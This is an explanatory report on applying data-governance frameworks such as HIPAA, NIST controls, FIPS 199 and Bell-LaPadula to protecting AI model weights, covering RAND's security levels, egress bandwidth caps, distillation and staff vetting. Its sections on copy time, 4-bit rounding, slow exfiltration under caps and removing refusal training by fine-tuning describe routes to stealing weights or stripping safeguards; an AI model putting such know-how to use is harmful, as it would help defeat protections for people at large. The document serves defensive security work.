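# Data governance for sensitive records and its use in controlling access to AI model weights

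## How sensitive records are protected, and what model weights are

Data governance is the practice of deciding who in an organisation may read, change, keep and delete its data, and of enforcing those decisions. Hospitals, banks and government departments have applied it for decades to patient files, account records and classified papers. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) hold a newer kind of sensitive data, the weights of their models. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has a copy of them and knows the model's design can run the model without the developer's involvement.

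When a nurse opens a patient's file, the hospital's system checks her password and her job, shows her a few pages, and records that she looked. When an engineer starts a program that loads a model's weights onto a group of servers, the company's system similarly checks a credential and logs the event. But the engineer doesn't read the weights, which would be meaningless on a screen. The servers read them in full, repeatedly, for as long as the model stays in service. This raises the question of how many of the controls that protect the patient's file would also protect the weights.

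### What a data governance framework contains

A data governance framework is an organisation's set of rules and duties for its data. The organisation usually starts by classifying each kind of data by the harm that its disclosure, alteration or loss would do. A hospital might label its canteen menu public, its staff rota internal and its HIV test results restricted. Access rules state which people and programs may open data with each label. Logging rules govern the record of who did what to which data and when. Retention rules set how long the hospital keeps a file and how it then destroys it. Each set of data also has a named owner, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for choosing its label or refusing requests for access.

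Much of this is written down in four documents, some of them binding and some not.

The HIPAA Security Rule, a United States regulation, binds most hospitals, doctors and health insurers, along with the contractors who handle patient data for them. Its technical section, 45 CFR 164.312, lists five standards: access control, audit controls, integrity, authentication and transmission security (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*). It limits access to "persons or software programs" with the proper rights, so it already allows for users who are not people. Some of the detailed specifications are "required", while others, including encryption, are "addressable", which means that an organisation may decide against one if it documents its reasons and adopts a reasonable alternative where there is one. The Department of Health and Human Services has proposed a stricter version, but according to Davis Wright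 Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), it has moved its target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The draft would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards", and software makers object in EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the draft never names those standards.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) is also law, and it covers all kinds of personal data. Article 32, *Security of processing*, requires security "appropriate to the risk". An organisation may take cost and the state of the art into account, but it must assess the risk to individuals' rights and freedoms, not the risk of its own losses.

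ISO/IEC 27001 is a voluntary international standard that is mainly about management. According to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an organisation following it assesses its risks, plans security measures to match, trains its staff, audits itself and keeps improving. An annex lists 93 controls under four headings (organisational, people, physical and technological). Organisations can seek a certificate, and tens of thousands have one.

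The most detailed list of controls is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a 492-page catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency, usually called SP 800-53. NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk management, and last updated them in August 2025. MSSP Alert's *NIST Widens Security, Privacy Framework Beyond Federal Government* explains that federal agencies outside national security must comply by law. For private companies, including AI developers, the catalogue is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

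### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group the aims of these controls under three terms that appear in both ISO/IEC 27001 and Article 32 of the GDPR. Confidentiality is protection against unauthorised reading or copying. Integrity is protection against unauthorised or improper change. Availability means that authorised people and programs can get the data when they need it.

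A clerk who looks up a neighbour's test results breaches confidentiality. If somebody alters the blood type in a file, the file loses its integrity, even if nobody outside the ward sees it. Ransomware that locks a hospital out of its own records attacks availability. A measure that protects one of these properties can weaken another. A backup in a second city makes the hospital less likely to lose the file, but gives a thief another place to steal it from.

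For weights, the corresponding harms are theft, tampering and outage. Theft gets most of the attention. Tampering may be harder to notice in weights than in a patient's file, since a doctor can see that a blood type looks wrong but nobody can spot the changed numbers among billions by looking. It may also matter more over time. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that a country whose models had caught up with its rival's would still have strong reasons to sabotage the rival's models, above all once AI does much of the work of AI research. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working to protect AI companies against the most capable states. Her argument is a forecast about incentives, and she offered no case of such sabotage, but it is a good reason to treat who can read the weights and who can change them as separate questions.

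### What weights are, and what touches them

A large language model works by carrying out a long series of arithmetic operations. Its architecture fixes the order of the operations, and its weights are the numbers used in them, arranged in large grids. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND estimated that the weights of the leading models took up terabytes of storage and expected them to grow. The report has shaped most later discussion of the subject.

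Training starts with the weights set to random numbers. A program takes a stretch of text from the training data, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times, on thousands of chips at once. The training data is a large collection of text, code and images. Developers often collect it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so, as RAND points out, they have less exclusive control over it than over the weights. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, because a hardware failure could otherwise erase weeks of work. One run can leave many checkpoints, and the late ones may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

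During training, a program constantly reads and rewrites the weights. People choose the settings, start the run, watch graphs of its progress and restart it when it fails, but they don't edit the weights by hand.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, for example to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. It works the same way as earlier training, but access is messier because many researchers may each start their own jobs, and each job typically reads an existing set of weights and writes a new or altered one. Some developers also sell fine-tuning to customers, who send in their data and use the altered model without receiving its weights.

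Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Servers load the weights into their chips' memory and read them again for every fragment of a word the model produces. This does not ordinarily change the weights. The public sends and receives text through an application programming interface (API), a controlled gateway between the customer's software and the developer's. Staff use the model internally in much the same way. In on-premises deployment, however, a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines, so its administrators have custody of the weights. RAND treats training, research, internal use, the public API and on-premises deployment as five separate environments, each of which needs protection.

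At every stage, then, programs are the main users of the weights. RAND observed that most uses do not require flexible read access to all of the weights, so a developer can put a narrow software interface between its staff and the file. However, researchers who study a model's inner workings examine its weights directly, and an engineer who moves a model to new hardware may have to convert the whole file.

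Their size makes weights easier to guard than a patient's file in one respect, because nobody can memorise terabytes. A nurse can remember a diagnosis and repeat it elsewhere, and an AI company's know-how can leak in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, found that such know-how was spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and was sometimes small enough to pass on in a casual conversation. A company can also keep weights on a few central servers, though companies have not always done so. In May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops, but she expected the practice to decline.

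### RAND's attackers and security levels

How well a set of model weights is protected depends on who is trying to steal it, and the usual framework for describing this comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's concluding chapter says 31), including fourteen senior staff from frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and six national security officials. With their help, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to armed break-in, and sorted possible attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", or OC. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a system would need to withstand it.

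| Attacker class | Who this includes | Rough size of one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers, capable groups making a low-priority attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | SL3 |
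| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. For the nurse and the engineer, the difference between SL2 and SL3 matters most because both are insiders, people whose jobs give them some access. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

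To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method of theft was for each class of attacker. A measure against a particular method generally went into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. RAND describes the scores as a rough "center of mass" of expert opinion, not as averages. Relying on judgement was reasonable because most operations by well-resourced states never become public, so a count of known attacks would make those states look weaker than they are. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, so those levels rest on something like professional consensus. SL4 and SL5 are closer to an informed proposal, because some experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

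RAND based the scale only on the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and expressly set aside their integrity and availability. A system built to SL3 should resist a disgruntled employee who wants to copy the weights, but the level does not indicate whether it would resist one who wants to alter them. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 facilities, is meant to protect the integrity of weights as well as their confidentiality.

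The 2024 report is also a poor guide to how well companies protect their weights now. It described what each level would require and concluded that no one could yet achieve SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, but she said this was her own impression and that no company publishes such a figure. The report's vocabulary has lasted, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five classes unchanged in July 2026. The budgets in those classes are probably the most outdated part, since they measure an attack by the human specialists it needs, and AI systems can now do part of a specialist's work.

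### A test for whether a control transfers

Every control on records rests on assumptions about the asset, its users and the harm. A patient's file is small and useful by itself, people read it, and a leak mostly harms the patient. Model weights are useful only if nearly complete, they are read almost entirely by programs, and a theft could harm people with no connection to the company. A control can therefore be tested by listing its assumptions on these points and checking whether each one holds for weights.

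The same control can work for one route to the weights and fail for another. Automatic logoff, an addressable item in the HIPAA rule, ends a session after a period of inactivity and is designed for users who may walk away from an unlocked screen. It does nothing for inference, because a server that answers questions all day is never inactive. But an engineer can leave a workstation unlocked just as hospital staff can, and someone could use it to start copying the weights, so automatic logoff is useful there.

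HIPAA's mandatory emergency access procedure carries over poorly to model weights for a different reason. Hospitals need a way to bypass their own access controls because a patient may die while a doctor waits for permission, and they accept that some staff will look at files improperly as a result. RAND's SL5 measures instead rule out any alternative means of recovering a lost encryption key and put security well ahead of keeping the system running. That makes sense if losing access causes an outage at worst, while a way around the controls could let someone steal the model, but it makes less sense if a hospital has come to depend on the model.

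## What a copied set of weights costs, and how outgoing data can be limited

The usual argument for guarding model weights more tightly than patient records is that an AI developer can lose everything with one file, whereas a hospital that loses one patient's file harms one patient. This argument depends on three claims. The first is that part of a model is worth little, while part of a patient database is enough to harm the people in it. The second is that a full copy of the weights gives a thief lasting use of the model outside the developer's safeguards. The third is that the developer can't recall the copy once it is stolen.

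This is all roughly true, but a thief needs less than the full file, and the inability to undo a leak hurts patients at least as much as developers. These details also determine how much a developer gains by limiting outgoing data, which protects weights much better than records.

### What a thief gains from one copy

A model passes its input through a long chain of calculations, so half of the weights usually produce nonsense. Theft therefore does almost no harm until the thief has enough of the weights to run the model. A hospital can lose its whole patient database just as a developer can lose all of its weights, but the harm from stolen records grows with each file taken, because half of the database contains complete files on half of the patients.

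A thief may not need the whole file of weights. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number. Rounding every weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, and RAND noted that 4-bit versions of models still perform decently. Many developers also build models as a "mixture of experts", in which only some blocks of weights are used for any given piece of text. RAND warned that even a quarter of such a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. It advised developers to assume that the effective size of their weights is at most a tenth of the size of the file in memory. It doubted that 1 percent of the weights would be of much use to anyone, but said this assessment might change.

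The claim about lasting use holds up better. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that a thief could run stolen weights on outside computers, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. Many of those safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a thief would not have to run them. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters and is open to the public, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the weights, but Anthropic thought that fine-tuning would probably remove it easily.

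A thief also avoids most of the cost of a model, because someone else has paid to train it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of generating a thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, at less than half a cent. Those figures are from 2024, but training a model still costs far more than running it. The thief does need suitable machines. A 4-bit copy that takes up 500 gigabytes (GB) requires at least seven chips with 80 GB of memory each. A criminal group could rent those chips, but few hobbyists own them.

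Neither stolen weights nor leaked medical records can be recalled, and a leaked HIV test result can harm a patient for life. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, sometimes for free. Its danger may not fall as quickly, because a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon could still do so after better models appeared. So the developer's loss from a theft probably shrinks within a few years at most, while the risk to everyone else depends on whether defences improve or the same abilities become freely available anyway.

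### Two models that leaked

By 2024, the weights of one leading model had permanently leaked, and RAND thought a second leak arguably counted too. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had put them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. The leaked file was a reduced-precision version, but people still compared it with GPT-4.

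Neither company could get its weights back. But LLaMA's commercial value didn't last, because Meta released a stronger successor, Llama 2, that July and let most businesses use it for free. Both leaks are weak evidence of what would follow the theft of a closely held frontier model, because the two companies had already shared the weights with outsiders and the models were far less capable than today's.

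In both leaks, the copy seems to have come from somebody who had received the weights legitimately, so limiting the data that leaves the developer's own network would have stopped neither. The files were also small by current standards. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 GB at 16 bits each.

### How long a copy takes

Size matters because a thief on the network has to move the whole file through whatever connection is available:

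copy time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data leaves

The defender wins if somebody notices the copying and stops it before it finishes:

copy time > detection time + response time

Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes (TB) and a hospital's patient records fill 10 gigabytes (GB). A fast connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB each second, since a byte has eight bits, so copying out the full weights takes about 27 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing data at 1 megabyte (MB) per second, the same copy takes about 23 days. The last column below uses a much stricter cap of 100 GB a year, or 5 percent of the weights, a proportion that RAND suggested for its level SL4.

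| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 MB per second | At 100 GB per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 23 days | 20 years |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 minutes | 6 days | 5 years |
| Weights at RAND's tenfold discount | 200 GB | 3 minutes | 2 days | 2 years |
| Patient records | 10 GB | 8 seconds | under 3 hours | 5 weeks |

Under the same 1 MB cap, copying the full weights takes more than three weeks, while copying the hospital's records takes an afternoon. Interrupting the theft also protects the weights better than the records. If the hospital cuts the connection after one hour, the thief already has more than a third of the records, whereas if the developer cuts it after two days, the thief has less than a tenth of the full file, which probably isn't enough to run the model.

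Detection time is the least certain number in this calculation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident that gives a rough idea of it. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models without permission. One, Claude Mythos Preview, was reachable for roughly two weeks. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the delay came before the company noticed.

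The contractors never reached any weights, and a developer presumably watches those more closely. But with a similar two-week delay, a cap of 1 MB per second would be low enough to protect the full file, which would take 23 days to send, but not the 4-bit copy, which would take six. To make sending the 4-bit copy take two weeks, the developer would have to lower the cap to about 400 kilobytes (KB) per second.

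A thief could also stay well below the cap. At a tenth of it, the 4-bit copy would take about 58 days, and the traffic might never look unusual. RAND states its limits as totals per month or year, which guards against slow theft better than an alarm that reacts only to sudden bursts. The rate in the formula has to be the total across every route out of the system. Three gateways that each allow 1 MB per second would cut the time for the 4-bit copy from six days to two.

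The formula also does not apply to someone who can plug in a storage device. Five hundred gigabytes fit on a memory card, so RAND's SL4 measures keep phones, laptops and USB sticks away from the machines that hold weights.

### Searching for content or limiting volume

Hospitals and banks already check what leaves their networks, mostly with data-loss-prevention tools, which scan outgoing emails, uploads and files copied to USB sticks for content they can recognise. Payment card numbers are fairly easy to find because the last digit is calculated from the others, so a tool can ignore most other sixteen-digit numbers. A hospital can also load the tool with its patients' names and record numbers, or with digital fingerprints of particular documents. If the tool finds a match, it blocks the message or warns the sender.

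Weights are much harder to recognise than patient records. Weight files usually come in one of a few standard formats, so a tool can catch an engineer who carelessly uploads one, but their contents look like arbitrary numbers. A fingerprint of the exact file stops matching once a thief has rounded or encrypted the numbers. Encryption also hides patient records from the tool, and some organisations respond by blocking any encrypted file they can't open. That rule would be harder for an AI developer to apply, because its machines constantly exchange encrypted data with customers and other data centres.

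An egress bandwidth limit restricts how much data can leave, whatever the data contains. Disguising the weights therefore doesn't help a thief, who can only try to make them smaller. The limit is nearly useless against the most common kind of leak from a hospital, because so little data is involved. A clerk who emails a friend one neighbour's test results sends a few kilobytes, which no workable limit would stop, though a content filter might. A limit also can't protect an AI developer's know-how, which can fit in a chat message. The developer needs both kinds of control but should rely mainly on the bandwidth limit to protect the weights.

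### Anthropic's limits and the proposed ones

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put in place "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which limit the rate of outgoing data. They were among more than 100 security controls, and the company described them as more specific to weights than the rest. If unusual bandwidth use suggested a possible theft, its systems could block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems.

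In the fuller report, Anthropic called the limits an "experimental" control and saw them as preparation in case it eventually had to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. It also said that to set a cap, staff first had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and how, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Any organisation that sets a cap, including a hospital, would probably benefit in the same way.

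Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, no longer called the controls preliminary. It claimed only that they make copying "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", and Anthropic repeated this description in an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The February report also excluded two groups from the scope of the whole security programme: nation-state attackers with capabilities such as newly discovered software flaws, and "sophisticated insiders", which covered anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The programme therefore does not aim to stop the people best placed to start a copy, although a cap may well slow them down.

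*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists the bandwidth limits among ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have a known weakness. The security sections of the May 2025 and February 2026 reports also give no figure for the cap or for detection time. Omitting these figures makes sense because a thief could use them to plan a copy, but without them nobody outside the company can check whether copying the weights would take longer than detecting and responding to the theft.

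RAND proposed that at SL3, developers may let researchers run any code they like on the weights if the total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. The SL4 limit is about 5 percent, but it covers every network connection to the protected machines. It is also enforced physically, for instance by a cable that can't carry more, so an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it. RAND said that finding the right threshold would need more research.

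At SL5, no more than 50 GB a month may leave the isolated network, counting discs and paper as well as cables. At that rate, a full 4-bit copy of the hypothetical 2 TB model could leave in ten months, so the design also depends on other rules. Several people must review and approve anything that leaves, and each storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

One of RAND's examples for SL3 has a similar gap. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB per month for each approved researcher and a maximum of, say, 50 accounts. A single researcher would need more than 20 years to remove a 4-bit copy of a 1 TB model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. The yearly limit of 1 percent would stop that attacker only if the developer enforced it across all accounts combined.

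A proposed standard for SL5 takes the physical cap further. Under the design in *Security Architecture Overview*, the developer keeps its whole development network air-gapped and puts the weights in "weight enclaves", which are more isolated zones within it. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Training, fine-tuning and internal use of the model happen inside the enclaves because they need direct access to the weights. When AI models carry out research experiments, the experiments run in confined environments elsewhere on the network. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail.

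A limit on outgoing data mainly hinders training. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which then have to exchange updates about as large as the weights. Anything over the limit would have to travel on encrypted storage media, and *Security Architecture Overview* acknowledges that this may make training across sites infeasible. It suggests a daily exchange of updates by physical media for some kinds of training, but calls this speculative and lists the problem as an open question. The media could also be stolen, so the security of the weights would then depend on the encryption and on whoever holds the keys.

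A developer can test whether its isolation works. RAND's SL4 measures include a program, placed among the protected machines, that keeps trying to copy itself out and contact a computer on the internet. A team also looks for ways out that the program would miss. A hospital could test its own isolation the same way.

### What legitimate traffic requires

A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic the organisation needs. RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts about limiting output. Some thought it was extremely useful for prevention and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm that work. RAND didn't report how many took each side.

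Much of the disagreement may have arisen because the experts had different systems in mind. Researchers mostly need to see graphs, logs and short pieces of text, and RAND notes that a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second. A server that returns at most 400 KB per hour, RAND's example, would give a researcher plenty to read but release only about 3.5 GB in a year. A strict cap looks practical for this kind of work, though some research software would need rewriting because it was designed for full access to the weights.

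Outgoing data is much harder to limit for a public chatbot. If the imaginary 2 TB model may send out 5 percent of its size each year, it can send about 3 KB per second, or around 800 tokens of English text at roughly four bytes each. That is enough for 16 customers at 50 tokens per second each. Answering 10,000 people at once takes about 2 MB per second, and a thief who could fill that whole connection with weights would have the 4-bit copy in three days. Pictures and sound would require far more data.

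RAND's design eases the problem by applying the cap separately to each protected group of machines, and a group may be as small as one server. A company with a thousand servers can then serve many more customers. However, an attacker who broke into all of them could take a different piece of the weights from each, so the company would still need to monitor the total data leaving its servers.

It can also send customers' answers through a separate channel and tightly cap all other outgoing data. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as answers. Content inspection becomes useful again here, because an answer to a customer should look like text. RAND's SL3 monitoring includes a search for large amounts of output that no human could read. An interface that returns only answers, or confidential computing, can make it harder to get the weights into that channel.

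The cap also needs an exception for authorised copies, because a developer that opens a new data centre has to send the full weights there. Somebody must therefore be able to lift or bypass the cap, and an attacker may find it easier to impersonate that person than to wait 23 days.

### Distillation

Even if a limit on outgoing data completely prevented the weights from being copied, a rival could still train its own model on the outputs of the protected one. This is called distillation, and the model that supplies the outputs is usually the stronger of the two. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

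On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), a notice from a security network for water utilities, names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the agencies alleged the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies' advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quoted the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

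These are one government's accusations against its main rival's companies. American developers had made similar ones in February, but the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' data, so the two sets of claims don't necessarily confirm each other. The February figures help explain why the practice is hard to stop. Just Security reported Anthropic's finding that three of the companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. For this sort of reason, RAND had recommended in 2024 that developers look for distillation across all users at once as well as account by account.

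The volumes are also tiny compared with the weights. Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 GB, a fiftieth of the imaginary model's full file, and could be sent out in half a day at 1 MB per second. The developer wants this data to go out because customers pay for it. Encrypting the weight file or limiting who may open it does not affect this transfer.

A developer loses less to distillation than to a theft of weights. The rival gets training material on the tasks it asked about, but still needs its own model and the computing power to train it. It also has to repeat the process when a better model appears. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as developers get better at detecting and blocking distillation.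 But the two kinds of loss look similar in their effect on safeguards. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's protections against uses such as bioweapons development.

Developers can make their models' outputs less useful for training other models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes two measures the company uses. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, and a smaller model shortens and rewords the main model's remarks between steps of a task. Anthropic tested this by training other models on Claude's output. The measures clearly reduced those models' gains in coding and cyber-offence, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them, and at that point applied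 them only to Fable 5. It also counts a distillation attack as potentially successful at about 10,000 transcripts, far fewer than the millions of exchanges alleged in February.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the company's view that stricter checks on customers and measures against distillation increase the incentive to steal a model's weights, because they make its abilities harder to get in other ways. A developer that makes its model's answers harder to learn from should therefore tighten its bandwidth limits at the same time.

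## Classifying weights, checkpoints and training data by sensitivity

Tight limits on outgoing data slow research and make it harder to serve customers, so a developer has to decide which files need them. Hospitals, banks and governments make this kind of decision by classifying their data, and each label determines which controls apply.

A developer has few models and knows where it keeps them, so it can easily label their weights. Choosing the right label is harder, because nobody can tell how dangerous a model is by opening the file.

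### Rating the harm with FIPS 199

US federal agencies rate their unclassified data using NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. For each type of information, an agency separately rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A limited adverse effect is rated low, a serious one moderate, and a severe or catastrophic one high. Harm to people is rated high rather than moderate if it involves loss of life or life-threatening injury. An agency can rate the confidentiality of public information "not applicable", but it must always rate integrity and availability as low, moderate or high.

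A hospital's payroll file lists salaries, bank accounts and tax numbers. A leak would expose staff to fraud, which is significant harm but not life-threatening, so the file rates moderate for confidentiality. Someone who changed the account numbers could divert a month's wages, so it also rates moderate for integrity. Losing access to the file for a day might make the hospital pay people late, so it rates low for availability.

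The agency rates a whole computer system by taking, for each property, the highest rating of anything it stores. NIST calls this the high-water mark. If the payroll file shares a server with drug dosages, where a wrong number could kill a patient, the server's integrity rating rises to high. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall level, which determines its minimum controls.

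The same steps work for the weights of a frontier model. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, theft of the weights could lead to deaths, so the confidentiality rating is high. The integrity rating is also high if hospitals or government departments rely on the model's answers. An outage would cost the developer money and annoy its customers, so the availability rating is probably moderate. The table gives illustrative ratings for the weights and for a collection of training text.

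| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Drug dosages | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Frontier model weights | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Training text from public websites | Not applicable | High | Low | High |

The training text does not need to be secret, but an attacker who planted passages in it might corrupt the model, so its integrity rating matches the model's. A developer should keep all three ratings, because if it kept only the last column, it would guard public web pages against theft as strictly as its weights.

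The scale also has too few grades for severe harms. One patient's death and a million deaths are both rated high, so the drug dosages and the weights get the same rating. This was less of a problem for the US government because FIPS 199 doesn't cover classified information, which has its own labels. An AI developer that adopts the method needs at least one grade above high.

One of the standard's footnotes requires agencies to protect password files and encryption keys at the level of the most sensitive data on the system. A key that unlocks a model's weights should likewise carry the same label as the weights. It may be only 32 bytes long, so someone could copy it out under any bandwidth limit.

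### No reading up, no writing down

A label has no effect until a system enforces it. The best-known rules for doing so come from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked them out in the early 1970s at MITRE, a research organisation, for the US Air Force. In the Bell-LaPadula model, every file has a label, such as secret or top secret, and every person or program has a level on the same scale:

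reading allowed only if: reader's level ≥ file's label

writing allowed only if: file's label ≥ writer's level

The rule against reading up stops a clerk with a secret clearance from opening a top-secret file. The rule against writing down stops a program running at top secret from saving anything in a secret file. This applies even when a trustworthy general is running the program, because the program could contain hidden code that copies what the general reads, and the system can't distinguish that copy from a harmless note. Labels can also name compartments, such as a particular project, and a reader then needs clearance for the project as well as the level.

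Bell and LaPadula assumed that every file has a correct label and that labels don't change in ways that break the rules while files are in use. They also had to make an exception for "trusted" programs, which may write to files below their own level because somebody has checked that they release only what they should. The rules protect only confidentiality, so a program at the lowest level may overwrite a top-secret file. A developer therefore needs other rules for changes to its weights.

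Training a model follows both rules, since the program reads public text and writes secret weights. Inference breaks the second rule, against writing to a lower level, because the server reads weights with the highest label and sends its answers to a public with no clearance. Under a strict reading, no company could sell access to a secret model. The developer therefore has to make an exception and treat the inference server as a trusted program, and most of the protection depends on that exception. A bandwidth limit makes it safer by restricting how much the server can release, even if somebody takes it over.

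A model's answers are hard to classify. One answer reveals almost nothing about the weights, but millions can be used to train a rival's model. For this reason, *Threat Model*, part of the standard that the SL5 Task Force is writing for the highest security level, lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect. A developer could treat a single answer as public and a large collection as sensitive.

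Weights are much easier to label than records. Hospital staff write notes all day, and each note could contain something that changes its label. At an AI developer, a program creates every checkpoint and can label it when saving the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described weights as concrete files in well-defined locations, with specific patterns of access in each environment. A company could realistically keep a complete list of its weight files, which few hospitals could do for their documents.

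### Grading people and grading models

Governments use two scales, one for documents and one for the people cleared to read them. The SL5 Task Force has worked mostly on the second. SL5 Task Force's *About* page describes a non-profit that started in March 2025, with a core team leading about 100 technical contributors from AI companies, government and data centres. Its Sensitivity Levels framework, or SenL, sorts staff into five tiers by the sensitivity of what they can reach. *Security Architecture Overview* and SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* set out how the demands rise:

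| Demand | Lowest tier (SenL-1) | Highest tier (SenL-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and their references |
| Repeat screening | Every 18 months | Every 13 months |
| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems |
| Duties | Standard non-disclosure agreement | Special protocols for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the job |

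The interviews begin at SenL-4. A company also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive role or when monitoring turns up something worrying. The gap between 18 and 13 months is small, so most of the extra protection has to come from deeper vetting and closer monitoring.

The tiers depend on access rather than seniority. *Security Architecture Overview* requires SenL-5 for anyone who enters a "Red Zone", an area that may hold protected information, without an escort. An electrician who works there alone would need it, while a senior manager who never goes in might not. The document also places every access point to the isolated network inside a Red Zone. On a literal reading, every researcher who uses that network without an escort needs the top tier, which would leave little use for the middle tiers.

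Companies can run SenL by themselves. The same standard discusses an alternative, a formal partnership with the government that uses official investigators. The SL5 Task Force says this would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority. It still calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research.

Grading people by what they can access only works if someone has already decided what is sensitive. The standard divides models into just two groups, depending on whether they pass capability thresholds. Those that pass are "covered models". *Threat Model* lets each organisation set its own thresholds, so one developer could protect its model to this standard while another with an equally dangerous model does not.

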